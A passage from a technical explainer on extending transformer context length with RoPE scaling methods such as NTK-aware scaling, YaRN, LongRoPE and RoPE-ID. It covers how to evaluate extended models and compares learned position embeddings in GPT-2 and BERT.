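| 4 | 3.84 | over 10 |
| 8 | 4.24 | over 10 |

An engineer can compensate by entering a larger s than the extension requires. Keeping pair 46 within its 0.87 turns at 65,536 tokens requires an s of about 45, which gives a base of about 473,000. Peng and colleagues say engineers usually have to find the best base by trial and error, which makes fine-tuning more expensive.

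*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) offers a formula instead, based on the boundary between finished and unfinished circles. The new base has to be at least

b′ = b^(ln(sL/2π) / ln(L/2π))

which is about 515,000 in the example. According to Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LongRoPE2*, this is the most widely adopted way of choosing an NTK-based base. Li warns against treating the paper's relation between base and length as a hard limit for other models, because the evidence comes mainly from LLaMA 2.

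### Counting turns

NTK-by-parts, also by bloc97, decides how much to slow each circle from the number of turns it made in training:

turns_i = L/λ_i

If a circle made less than one turn, the rule divides its frequency by s. If it made more than 32 turns, the rule leaves it alone. In between, the rule blends the two frequencies:

new θ_i = (1 − γ_i) θ_i/s + γ_i θ_i, with γ_i = (turns_i − 1)/31

The lower threshold separates the unfinished circles from the rest, but the upper one has no such geometric basis. Peng and colleagues found by experiment that thresholds of 1 and 32 work well for Llama models, and they advise tuning both for other models.

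In the example, pairs 0 to 20 keep their speeds, pairs 21 to 45 get a blend of their original and slowed speeds, and pairs 46 to 63 slow by a factor of 16. The ramp is linear in turns, but the number of turns falls geometrically from each pair to the next. Pair 26 therefore slows by a factor of 2, pair 32 by 4.4 and pair 40 by 10.6.

YaRN uses the same frequencies and also changes the attention scores. The table gives wavelengths in tokens, and its last row is the sum over all 64 circles, each with a radius of 1.

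| | Original | Equal stretching | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts and YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 0 | 6.28 | 101 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| Pair 32 | 628 | 10,050 | 2,570 | 2,740 |
| Pair 63 | 54,400 | 870,600 | 870,600 | 870,600 |
| Squared distance between neighbours | 3.81 | 0.016 | 3.04 | 3.81 |

The two unequal rules treat pair 32 almost alike but differ more at the thresholds. NTK-aware scaling slows pair 20 by a factor of 2.4, while NTK-by-parts leaves its speed unchanged. Pair 46 slows by a factor of 7.6 under NTK-aware scaling and 16 under NTK-by-parts, which keeps it at 0.87 turns over the new length, the same as in training.

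Peng and colleagues note that blending the wavelengths instead of the frequencies would also work. For pair 32, though, blending wavelengths would slow the rotation by a factor of 13, compared with 4.4 for blending frequencies.

### YaRN's factor on the scores

YaRN multiplies every attention score by 1/t, where

√(1/t) = 0.1 ln s + 1

With s = 16, the square root is 1.28 and the scores grow by a factor of 1.63. A program can multiply the stored sines and cosines by 1.28, which lengthens both queries and keys without changing the attention code. Every circle's radius grows by 28%.

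Larger scores help because softmax shares its weight among more tokens in a longer text. If one relevant token scores 8 points above all the others, it gets 42% of the weight among 4,096 tokens but only 4% among 65,536. Multiplying the scores by 1.63 raises the lead to 13 points and the token's weight in the longer text to 88%. This is more than the original 42%, but real scores vary much more than those in this example.

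Peng and colleagues found the formula by experiment rather than from such an argument. They tried different factors on LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and fitted a curve to the values that gave the lowest perplexity. On 896 documents of 16,000 tokens each, the best factor was mostly the same across documents and across positions within a document. The curve also suited Llama 2. For a version of Mistral 7B with a 128,000-token context, EleutherAI reports a coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.1.

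Su proposed a similar correction that affects only tokens beyond the training length. It multiplies the query at position n by

max(1, ln n / ln L)

At position 65,536 in the example, this is 1.33 and would bring the relevant token back to 40% of the weight. In Su's test on a small model trained on 512-token texts, it raised next-token accuracy at 4,096 tokens from 39.6% to 41.1%, and from 51.9% to 55.9% on text that repeats itself.

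### The four methods compared

Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with all four methods. They measured perplexity on the Proof-pile documents before fine-tuning and after 400 training steps on 32,000-token stretches of books. The original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05.

| Method | Untuned, 2,048 | Untuned, 16,384 | Untuned, 32,768 | Tuned, 2,048 | Tuned, 16,384 | Tuned, 32,768 |
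|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stretching | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 5.23 | 6.85 | over 10 | 4.39 | 3.21 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 | over 10 | over 10 | 4.14 | 3.12 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

Without fine-tuning, YaRN does better at 32,768 tokens than equal stretching does with it. NTK-by-parts uses the same frequencies as YaRN but fails without fine-tuning, so YaRN's advantage in that case comes from its larger attention scores. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the larger scores improve perplexity at 32,768 tokens by only 0.04, presumably because training can lengthen the queries and keys by itself.

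EleutherAI says that NTK-aware scaling beats equal stretching without fine-tuning but loses to it after fine-tuning. In this experiment, the fine-tuned NTK-aware model loses only near the limit. At 16,384 tokens, it is clearly better, with a perplexity of 3.21 against 3.97 for equal stretching.

The choice of method matters less for small extensions. When Peng and colleagues doubled Llama 2 7B's context length, the fine-tuned models had perplexities at 8,192 tokens of 3.34 with equal stretching and 3.35 with YaRN. YaRN needed 400 training steps, compared with 1,000 for equal stretching.

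The extended LLaMA models also got worse at tasks with short texts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing would score 25, the original model scored 35.7. After the 16-fold extension and fine-tuning, the scores were 25.9 with equal stretching, 27.7 with NTK-aware scaling, 32.7 with NTK-by-parts and 30.0 with YaRN. YaRN's larger attention scores may have hurt its result, since they also apply to short texts, which don't need them.

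Without fine-tuning, YaRN's lead also depends on the kind of text. Ding and colleagues extended Llama-2 7B's context to 16,384 tokens and tested it on mathematical documents and books.

| Method, no fine-tuning | Proof-pile (10 documents) | PG-19 books (5 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stretching | 4.93 | 20.49 |
| Dynamic NTK | 3.87 | 23.29 |
| YaRN | 3.25 | 87.89 |
| Searched factors | 3.13 | 11.34 |

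YaRN performs by far the worst on the books. Ding and colleagues observed that when YaRN extended a model to 8,000 tokens, perplexity jumped after about 7,000. There are only five samples, but the jump happens just before the limit, where the slow circles reach the last part of their trained range.

### Letting the scale factor grow with the text

With a fixed s, a model pays for the extension even on short texts. Dynamic scaling recalculates s as the text grows:

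s = max(1, l/L)

where l is the current length. The method first appeared in a Reddit post that combined it with NTK-aware scaling under the name dynamic NTK, but it works with any of the four rules. Untuned LLaMA 7B with dynamic YaRN has its original perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens, compared with 4.61 when s is fixed at 16. At 32,768 tokens both versions score 3.45.

With dynamic scaling, a model can no longer store rotated keys, because every change in s changes the frequencies and therefore the correct rotation of every earlier key.

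Suppose the model in the example stores the key at position 4,096 while s is still 1. On the slowest circle, the key has turned by 4,096 θ_63. When the text reaches 8,192 tokens, s is 2, and the newest query turns by 8,192 θ_63/2, which is the same angle. The gap between the two tokens therefore appears to be zero on that circle, although they are 4,096 positions apart.

Peng and colleagues therefore advise storing keys before rotation and rotating them all with the current frequencies. This takes more computation for each new token. The result still differs from a fresh run, because the stored keys in deeper layers depend on attention that the model computed with earlier values of s.

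### Searching for the factors

In LongRoPE, Ding and colleagues replaced the formulas with a computer search. Each pair has its own factor between 1 and 1.25s, in steps of 0.01, which gives about 10^167 possible combinations for s = 4. A slower circle must slow by at least as much as a faster one, which rules out most of them. The search starts from the factors of equal stretching, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, plus random variations on them. It keeps the combinations with the lowest perplexity on five books, changes and combines them, and repeats this up to 40 times.

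LongRoPE can also leave the first few tokens unstretched, because attention often gives them a lot of weight. This breaks the rule that equal gaps get equal angles. If a circle slows by a factor of 16 from position 32 onwards, the angle is 31θ at position 31 but 2θ at position 32. The gain was small. At 32,000 tokens it improved Llama-2's perplexity on books from 13.00 to 11.51 without fine-tuning, and at two million tokens it made no difference.

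To reach two million tokens, Ding and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2 7B at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens, then searched for a further eightfold extension without more training. Perplexity on books rose from 6.17 at 256,000 tokens to 7.08 at two million, so the model still worked at the longer length but predicted text less well. Applied to the same fine-tuned model, YaRN gave a perplexity of 8.27 at two million tokens, and equal stretching gave 20.17.

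Fine-tuning narrowed the advantage of the searched factors too. In an extension to 64,000 tokens, the perplexities on Proof-pile before fine-tuning were 72.54 with equal stretching, 4.15 with YaRN and 3.22 with searched factors. After fine-tuning, they were 2.44, 2.42 and 2.36.

However, the methods can differ more on other tests than they do in perplexity. Shang and colleagues used different methods to extend Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, and fine-tuned each version. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, YaRN scored 39.4, an NTK-based rule 49.4 and LongRoPE 53.7. The order was the same on MMLU, where the original model scored 70.8 and the extended versions scored 63.2, 66.4 and 67.3.

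YaRN slowed the unfinished circles by a factor of exactly 64, the ratio of the two lengths, and the two better methods slowed them by more. Shang and colleagues think that circles need this extra slowing because few words in the training text depend on others thousands of tokens away, so a model gets little training on the last part of a slow circle's range.

Large gaps are rare whatever the words mean. In a 4,096-token text, only about 2% of token pairs are more than 3,500 tokens apart. YaRN with s = 2 gives a gap of 7,000 tokens the angles of a gap of 3,500, so too little training on large gaps would also explain the jump in perplexity on books.

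Shang and colleagues built LongRoPE2 on this idea. It searches for the first circle that needs to be stretched by a factor of at least s. It tries factors from s to 2s for that circle and slower ones, and applies NTK-aware scaling to the faster ones. It measures perplexity only on a hidden passage that the model has to repeat, because ordinary perplexity depends mostly on words that can be predicted without distant text.

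The search moved the boundary from pair 31 to pair 25 in Phi3-mini and from pair 35 to pair 30 in Llama-3 8B. In both models, the circle at the new boundary makes about 2.7 or 2.8 turns in training. This supports a threshold somewhat above one turn, but two models are too few to determine its value.

To protect performance on short texts, LongRoPE2 trains one set of weights with two sets of frequencies, the original ones for short texts and the stretched ones for long texts. The program chooses between them by the length of the input. Shang and colleagues report that after training on 10 billion tokens, Llama-3 8B could use a context of 128,000 tokens and kept over 98.5% of its performance on short tasks.

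### The middle circles and a moving boundary

Tian and colleagues kept YaRN's thresholds and changed only the blend between them. In the example, pair 20 is the last one that keeps its speed and pair 46 is the first that slows by the full factor, 26 steps later. Their two versions of MrRoPE slow the pair n steps after pair 20 by these factors:

- MrRoPE-Uni: s^(n/26)
- MrRoPE-Pro: s^(n(n+1)/(26 × 27))

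For pair 32, the factors are 3.6 with MrRoPE-Uni and 1.9 with MrRoPE-Pro, compared with 4.4 with YaRN. MrRoPE-Pro applies most of the slowing at the slower end of the middle group.

Without fine-tuning, the perplexities of Llama-3 8B at 128,000 tokens were close: 2.34 with MrRoPE-Pro, 2.38 with YaRN and 2.41 with MrRoPE-Uni. The difference was clearer on RULER, both for this model, extended from 8,000 tokens, and for Qwen2.5-3B, extended from 32,000.

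| Model and method | 8k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, YaRN | 95.5 | 92.7 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, MrRoPE-Pro | 96.2 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, YaRN | 78.1 | 75.6 | 63.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MrRoPE-Pro | 82.3 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 53.2 |

So the middle circles' speeds do matter, at least without fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether the advantage survives it.

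Su had earlier recommended the opposite, giving the fast circles a larger share of the slowing. His mixed rule slows pair i by

exp(a(i + 1)^0.625)

with a chosen so that the slowest pair slows by s. In the example, pair 32 slows by a factor of 6.3 and even pair 0 slows by 1.2. On ordinary text at eight times the training length, his model predicted 40.1% of tokens correctly with this rule and 39.6% with one that spread the slowing evenly.

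The two results are compatible. Su's even rule, like NTK-aware scaling, slows the first unfinished circles too little. His mixed rule slows them by closer to the full factor, raising the slowdown for pair 46 from 7.7 to 9.8. MrRoPE already slows pair 46 by a factor of 16, so it can slow the faster circles less without creating new angles.

All these rules except the searches set the boundary from the training length alone. *Sliding Critical Band in RoPE-based Length Extrapolation*, a 2026 paper, reports that the circles that need stretching change with the extension ratio, in both artificial tasks and web text. They would not change if unfamiliar angles were the whole problem, because an unfinished circle reaches new angles in any longer text. LongRoPE's best factors also depended on the target length. A fixed pair of thresholds such as 1 and 32 may therefore suit some values of s better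 than others.

In Karypis and colleagues' models with learned frequencies, the dominant circle begins to raise the scores of distant tokens instead of lowering them soon after the training window ends. These models therefore failed more sharply on longer texts than ordinary RoPE models did. The researchers tried stretching only that circle and enlarging the scores, but this worked less well than the full YaRN recipe, so other circles need adjusting too.

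### Rules in released models

Early open models adopted the simpler rules. Peng and colleagues report that Code Llama used NTK-aware scaling with a hand-chosen base and that Qwen 7B used dynamic NTK. Ding and colleagues report in conference slides that Microsoft's Phi-3 128k series uses LongRoPE.

Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has a three-part rule in its published code. With L = 8,192, it keeps the frequency of a circle that makes more than four turns and divides the frequency by 8 if the circle makes less than one. In between, the new frequency is

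new θ_i = (1 − γ_i) θ_i/8 + γ_i θ_i, with γ_i = (turns_i − 1)/3

Shang and colleagues call this YaRN, but it is NTK-by-parts with an upper threshold of 4 instead of 32, and it does not rescale the attention scores. With Llama 3.1's base of 500,000, pairs 0 to 28 keep their speeds, whereas only pairs 0 to 18 would with a threshold of 32.

A factor of 8 is also less than the 16-fold extension from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, so it keeps the unfinished circles within their original range only up to 65,536 tokens. Shang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1's RULER scores fall significantly beyond 64,000 tokens. This may be a coincidence, because the model had trained on the larger angles by the end of Meta's six-stage, 800-billion-token extension.

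YaRN was common among open models in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use it with s = 32 to go from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. Qwen3 offers it as an option with s = 4 for texts beyond 32,768 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 still uses equal stretching, dividing every frequency by 8 in the layers that attend to the whole text, to go from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The factor of 8 is twice the ratio of the lengths, in line with Shang and colleagues' finding that a factor above s can work better.

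Other developers reduce the problem by using fewer circles. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) cites models from Cohere and Meta among those that leave RoPE out of some layers or combine it with attention to a limited window. Inkling, from 2026, doesn't use RoPE at all. In July 2026, Karypis and colleagues still described equal stretching, or NTK-by-parts with YaRN's factor on the scores, as the standard solution for models that use RoPE. The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their settings.

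## Testing an extended model and recognising what went wrong

No single test shows whether an extended model works. A sensible order is to measure perplexity by position, then ask the model to find a planted fact, then try harder long-text tasks, and finally repeat the short-text benchmarks. The early tests take little compute and expose gross errors quickly. The same tests should be run on the original model within its training length, because it may already have had some of the weaknesses.

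### Perplexity by position

A single perplexity for a long document averages over all its tokens, so it can hide a failure near the end. If a model has a perplexity of 3 on the first 64,000 tokens and 100 on the next 1,000, its perplexity on the whole text is 3.17. *Jet-Long* avoids this by measuring perplexity on only the 1,024 tokens that follow a context of a given length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and averaging over 100 books.

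Even a flat perplexity curve doesn't show that the model uses distant text, because the last few paragraphs are often enough to predict the next word. Gelberg and colleagues checked this by cropping the text to the training length. On texts up to twice that length, a model extended with YaRN but not fine-tuned kept a steady perplexity, and so did the model given only the cropped text. But neither model could retrieve facts placed far from the question.

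### Finding a planted fact

The passkey test hides a five-digit number in filler text to check whether a model can retrieve a token from a given distance. The test is easy because the number looks nothing like the filler.

Researchers also score the test differently. Peng and colleagues counted a length as within range if at least 80% of attempts succeeded, while Chen and colleagues required only 20%. For their longest models, Peng and colleagues made ten attempts at each length. A model that succeeds 75% of the time would still succeed on all ten attempts in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

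Their results include a clear disagreement between perplexity and retrieval. The perplexities below come from ten mathematical documents, cut to each length.

| 13B model | 32,768 tokens | 65,536 | 98,304 | 131,072 | Passkey range | Accuracy within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 2.63 | 2.41 | 2.37 | 2.54 | 128k | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 with YaRN, s = 16 | 2.50 | 2.29 | over 10 | over 10 | 64k | 97.5% |
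| Llama 2 with YaRN, s = 32 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.23 | 2.24 | 128k | 99.4% |

Code Llama's perplexity gets worse beyond about 100,000 tokens, but the model can still retrieve a passkey (a number hidden in the text) at 128,000. Averaging perplexity over the whole context makes the decline look smaller than it is. For the average to rise from 2.37 to 2.54, perplexity on the last 32,768 tokens alone must be about 3.1, compared with about 2.3 for YaRN with s = 32.

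Peng and colleagues also point to the 7B models, where YaRN with s = 32 retrieved passkeys more accurately than with s = 16 (99.4% against 96.3%) at a similar perplexity. This is weaker evidence because, with ten attempts per length, the percentages correspond to about one miss in 160 attempts for s = 32 and three in 80 for s = 16.

### How far to trust perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that low perplexity can accompany a wrong answer. Their proof concerns copying strings of zeros and ones, and it covers a class of transformers that includes those with RoPE. If such a model confidently copies every prefix of some infinite string, then for every large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

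For example, suppose a model always gives the digit 0 a probability of 0.999. On 999 zeros followed by a 1, it gets the last digit wrong, but its perplexity is 1.008, compared with 1.001 on 1,000 zeros. Veličković and colleagues saw the two perplexities converge as the strings grew, both in a small transformer trained to copy and in Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma results were noisier because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

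Perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Its perplexity is 1.65. A second model is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999, so its perplexity is 2.0. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would select the less accurate one.

Perplexity is more useful for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which perplexity on long texts did not predict how well different models understood them. But when researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with several extension methods, including equal stretching, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, perplexity on government reports correlated with scores on long-text tasks. This difference makes sense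 because separate models may split text into different tokens and train on different data, which changes perplexity for reasons unrelated to length.

The kind of text also matters. In Wu and colleagues' tests on long arithmetic sequences, equal stretching lowered perplexity, but most answers were still wrong. An engineer can reasonably use perplexity to reject a bad extension, but low perplexity alone doesn't show that an extension works.

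### Harder tests

RULER adds tasks such as finding one fact among several similar ones and counting words. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4,096-token texts and extended with YaRN without fine-tuning. At 16,384 tokens, the model scored 99.8% on the easiest task, finding a single planted fact. It scored 44.2% when similar facts were included as distractors, and 12.0% on finding the most frequent words. Those last two scores were only 73.6% and 27.4% at 4,096 tokens, so much of the weakness was there before the extension.

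The 99.8% also shows that YaRN doesn't always work like cropping. If the model had used only the last 4,096 tokens, it could have found only about a quarter of the facts, assuming they were evenly spread through the text. The crop comparison is therefore worth running on each model.

RULER's easy tasks can also fail to separate good models from bad ones. Li and colleagues compared ordinary RoPE, a hard cut-off and CoPE. All three scored between 97% and 100% on RULER's needle test up to 64,000 tokens, but their scores for summaries at that length ranged from 6.9 to 30.9.

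On a key lookup task from another benchmark, InfiniteBench, all three versions scored 6.2% at 8,000 tokens, 12.8% at 16,000 and about 25% at 32,000. Li and colleagues conclude that the task can't distinguish the methods. The scores roughly double each time the length doubles, as would happen if the test truncated a longer text of fixed length and removed most of the answers. An engineer should check that the text still contains the answer before blaming the model.

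### Short texts

The last step is to repeat the original benchmarks. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on answering science questions (ARC-Challenge), choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag), recalling general knowledge (MMLU) and avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model | Context | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4k | 53.1 | 77.8 | 43.8 | 39.0 |
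| Equal stretching, 7B | 32k | 47.6 | 76.1 | 43.3 | 39.2 |
| YaRN, 7B | 64k | 52.3 | 78.8 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| YaRN, 7B | 128k | 52.1 | 78.4 | 41.7 | 37.3 |
| Code Llama 7B | 100k | 39.9 | 60.8 | 31.1 | 37.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4k | 59.4 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 37.4 |
| YaRN, 13B | 64k | 58.1 | 82.3 | 52.8 | 37.8 |
| YaRN, 13B | 128k | 58.0 | 82.2 | 51.9 | 37.3 |
| Code Llama 13B | 100k | 40.9 | 63.4 | 32.8 | 43.8 |

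The YaRN paper describes the drops in benchmark scores as minimal, which is fair for most of them. The exception is the 13B model's MMLU score, which falls by 3.9 points with a 128k context window, about an eighth of its advantage over guessing.

Code Llama's much larger losses don't show that NTK-aware scaling does this much harm, because Meta also trained the model heavily on code, which probably reduced its general knowledge. The YaRN models were trained on books, which also differ from Llama 2's original training text. To separate the effect of stretching from the effect of the new text, an engineer can fine-tune an unstretched copy of the model on the same text.

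Comparing extended models only with each other can't reveal this kind of loss. Li and colleagues report that CoPE preserves short-text ability, with an MMLU score of 62.4 against 62.2 for ordinary RoPE. But both models had been through the same long-text training, and the comparison leaves out Llama-3 8B as it was before that training.

### How long inputs disable the attention sink

These tests detect failures but don't explain them. Wertheimer and colleagues looked for an explanation inside Llama-3 8B and ran further checks on Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B.

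Wertheimer and colleagues found that the keys in a head form one tight cluster and the queries another, roughly on opposite sides of the origin. Most dot products between them are therefore negative, though one might expect a query to point towards the keys it needs. Attention still works because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A matching key can stand out by scoring around zero while the others score well below it.

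The arrangement also lets the head do nothing. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no information to retrieve usually puts its weight on the first token, known as the attention sink. That token's key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero, which is higher than the negative scores of ordinary keys.

Suppose the sink scores 0 and 1,000 other keys score −8 each, so the sink gets 75% of the weight. If just ten of those keys rise to 2, the sink's share falls to about 1%, and the head mixes in information from tokens that normally get almost no weight.

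Long inputs can raise scores in this way because RoPE scatters the clusters of keys. If the keys start out nearly identical, rotating them by position spreads them along a single helix. Within the training length, they cover only an arc of each slow circle, so they stay on one side of the origin. Beyond that length, they spread around the circle.

In Llama-3, the band where queries and keys are largest turns by about 60 degrees over 8,192 tokens. The centre of mass of this arc lies at 95% of the radius from the circle's centre. Over 65,536 tokens, the band turns by about 480 degrees, and the centre of mass moves in to 21% of the radius. Each key keeps its length, but the cluster no longer has a clear direction, so some keys line up with queries by chance.

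Wertheimer and colleagues prove a version of this result for infinitely long text. If all keys point the same way before rotation, all their spread around the origin lies along one direction. Rotation reduces that direction's share of the spread to between 1/2 and 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. Llama-3 is still far from this limit at 65,536 tokens, since its slowest circle takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn.

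Measurements on Llama-3 fit the account. The sink's share of attention was stable up to the training length of 8,192 tokens, then dropped sharply towards zero. The highest dot product for each query rose with length. Neither change appeared with the unrotated queries and keys from the same run, so the larger number of tokens can't be the only cause.

This suggests how unfamiliar angles could cause the collapse. It doesn't prove that losing the sink is the cause, because scattered keys would also disturb ordinary retrieval. A direct test would be to raise the sink's score by hand in long texts and check whether the model recovers.

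### RoPE-ID

Wertheimer and colleagues conclude that a model's clusters must stay somewhat separated at every length, and that this separation must reach its minimum within the training length. Their method, RoPE-ID, leaves half of each head's coordinates unrotated, which keeps the clusters apart. The circles in the other half have wavelengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens, so even the slowest makes two turns in a 4,096-token training text.

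Beyond 4,096 tokens, the method also multiplies the attention scores by YaRN's factor, with s equal to the length of the text divided by 4,096. (One formula in the paper would stop growing at 4,096 tokens, but the paper's code uses YaRN's form.)

The researchers trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 4,096-token texts and tested them on RULER without further training.

| Method | 1B, 4k | 1B, 8k | 1B, 16k | 3B, 4k | 3B, 8k | 3B, 16k |
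|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Half the coordinates rotated, ordinary speeds | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| All rotated, every circle completes a turn | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID, scores not enlarged | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

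RoPE-ID does about as well as YaRN and doesn't need to know the length of the text in advance. On LongBench, a set of more realistic tasks, it scored higher than YaRN at 16,384 tokens with the 1B model (15.8 against 14.1) and lower with the 3B model (17.9 against 19.6). On short common-sense tests, its average score was within half a point of ordinary RoPE's. However, it has to be part of the model from the start of training.

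In the table, neither change works alone, so unrotated coordinates and fast circles both matter. This doesn't show that the attention sink is the reason, because the method also avoids unfamiliar angles and prevents the sum of cosines, which limits the base, from going negative.

The settings can probably be improved. Rotating a quarter of the coordinates instead of half raised the 1B model's score at 16,384 tokens from 30.8 to 36.4, but rotating only an eighth reduced it to 2.2. Letting the slowest circle make one turn instead of two reduced the score to 16.1.

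The researchers also fine-tuned 1B models in stages up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, YaRN scored 12.3 on RULER, RoPE-ID scored 19.8, and the two combined scored 29.2. The combination also scored best at every shorter length tested, so stretching the circles helps even a model designed to work without stretching.

### From symptom to cause

The length at which a failure begins is often the best clue to its cause. Rounding errors, for instance, grow gradually with position, so they are unlikely to cause a sudden collapse.

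| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse at the original training length | The program is still using the old frequencies | Print the frequencies that the running model uses |
| Sudden collapse at or just before the new limit | Slow circles reach new angles because s or the new base is too small | Compare each unfinished circle's turn at the failing length with its turn in training, and see whether the first token loses its attention weight there |
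| Blurred local order, such as swapped digits or the item next to the right one | The rule slowed the fast circles too much | Compare the squared distance between neighbouring positions before and after the change, then try a rule that spares the fast circles |
| Steady perplexity but missed facts | The model ignores distant text | Crop the text to the training length and see whether perplexity stays the same |
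| Loss on short texts | The stretched frequencies or enlarged scores also apply to short texts, or the fine-tuning text changed the model | Test the original weights with the new settings, and fine-tune an unstretched copy on the same text |
| Wrong output at every length | The program pairs coordinates differently from the one that trained the model, or uses the wrong base | Compare attention scores with the original program's for two tokens several places apart |
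| Good output at first, then errors as generation continues | Dynamic scaling changed s after the program had stored rotated keys | Process the same text again without stored keys |

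## Position vectors learned from data, compared with the designed ladder

A model can also learn its position vectors in training. It starts with a table of random numbers, one row per position, and adds row p to the embedding of the token at position p. Training then adjusts the rows like any other weights. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, works this way. The table in its smallest version has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, or about 786,000 of the model's 124 million weights. This design doesn't require circles, equal spacing, or even similar vectors for neighbouring positions.

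Vaswani and colleagues tried such a table in the original transformer. *Improve Transformer Models with Better Relative Position Embeddings* (2020) reports that they found the learned and sinusoidal versions "produced nearly identical results". But the comparison used short sentences, so it couldn't show the table's main drawback. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), that drawback is its failure to extend past the training length. A table with 1,024 rows has no vector for the 1,025th token.

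### The helix in GPT-2

Researchers can plot a learned table of position vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. In the smallest GPT-2, the first three directions account for about 90% of the variance, and the positions lie in order along a helix. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) credits the finding to Scherlis in 2022 and Yedidia in 2023.

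The plot leaves out position 0, whose vector lies far from the others. All but one of the nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, show a clear helix; the exception is GPT-2 XL. The Stanford helices have more turns and are less regular than OpenAI's, and three directions account for less of their variance. In OpenAI's models, the vectors for the first 100 or so positions lie partly along other directions, so the helix is less regular at that end.

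Ning and colleagues ran 128 book passages through GPT-2 Large, averaged the middle layers' vectors at each position, and kept six directions instead of three. All 15 pairs of directions showed a clear pattern along the sequence, so the helix is a three-dimensional view of a curve that needs more dimensions. In LLaMA, which uses RoPE and adds no position vectors, the same method gave a long tail of early positions leading into a cloud. Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether RoPE causes this or whether attention outputs become more alike as they average over more tokens.

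### Tables that look less like circles

Other models learned much rougher codes. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, compared GPT-2's position vectors with those of BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained differently. They fitted one linear formula to predict a position from its vector and another to predict which of two positions comes first. They also trained small text classifiers that started with each model's position vectors.

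| Code | Average error in position (tokens) | Errors in order | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | – | – | 78.0% |
| BERT | 34.1 | 19.7% | 78.7% |
| RoBERTa | 6.1 | 7.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.0 | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.1% | 79.8% |

Wang and Chen's conclusion that BERT's position table hasn't learned absolute positions is too strong, because always guessing the middle of the 512 positions would give an average error of 128 positions.

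The sinusoidal code scores perfectly on position because its slowest circles are almost straight over 512 tokens, so they work like a counter. Its 5.1% error on order is odd, because a formula that gives the exact position of each vector also gives their order by subtraction. The error probably comes from the fitting method, since the slowest sine changes by only about 0.05 over the whole range and needs very large weights. GPT-2's lead on this test therefore doesn't mean that its vectors contain more information about order.

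BERT's table also has a visible break at position 128. BERT was trained on 128-token texts first and 512-token texts later, and the later rows never fully matched the earlier ones. Wang and Chen attribute the general roughness to the training task. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so nearby words are often enough, whereas GPT-2 predicts each word using only the text before it. Batch size seems to matter too. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with 256 texts per step instead of up to 8,192, its table looked like BERT's without the break.

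A newer experiment shows that a BERT-type model can learn a very simple position code. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) modified NeoBERT, a recent relative of BERT, in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. They gave each token 48 coordinates for position and 720 for meaning, and kept the two groups separate except in the feed-forward layers. The attention scores also include a learned term for the gap between two tokens.

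The first two principal components account for 94.1% of the variance of the 48-coordinate table. Both are slow waves, with at least 98% of their power in the four lowest frequencies. In a baseline that adds an ordinary 720-coordinate table to the word vectors, the first two components account for 23.4% of the variance and consist mostly of fast waves.

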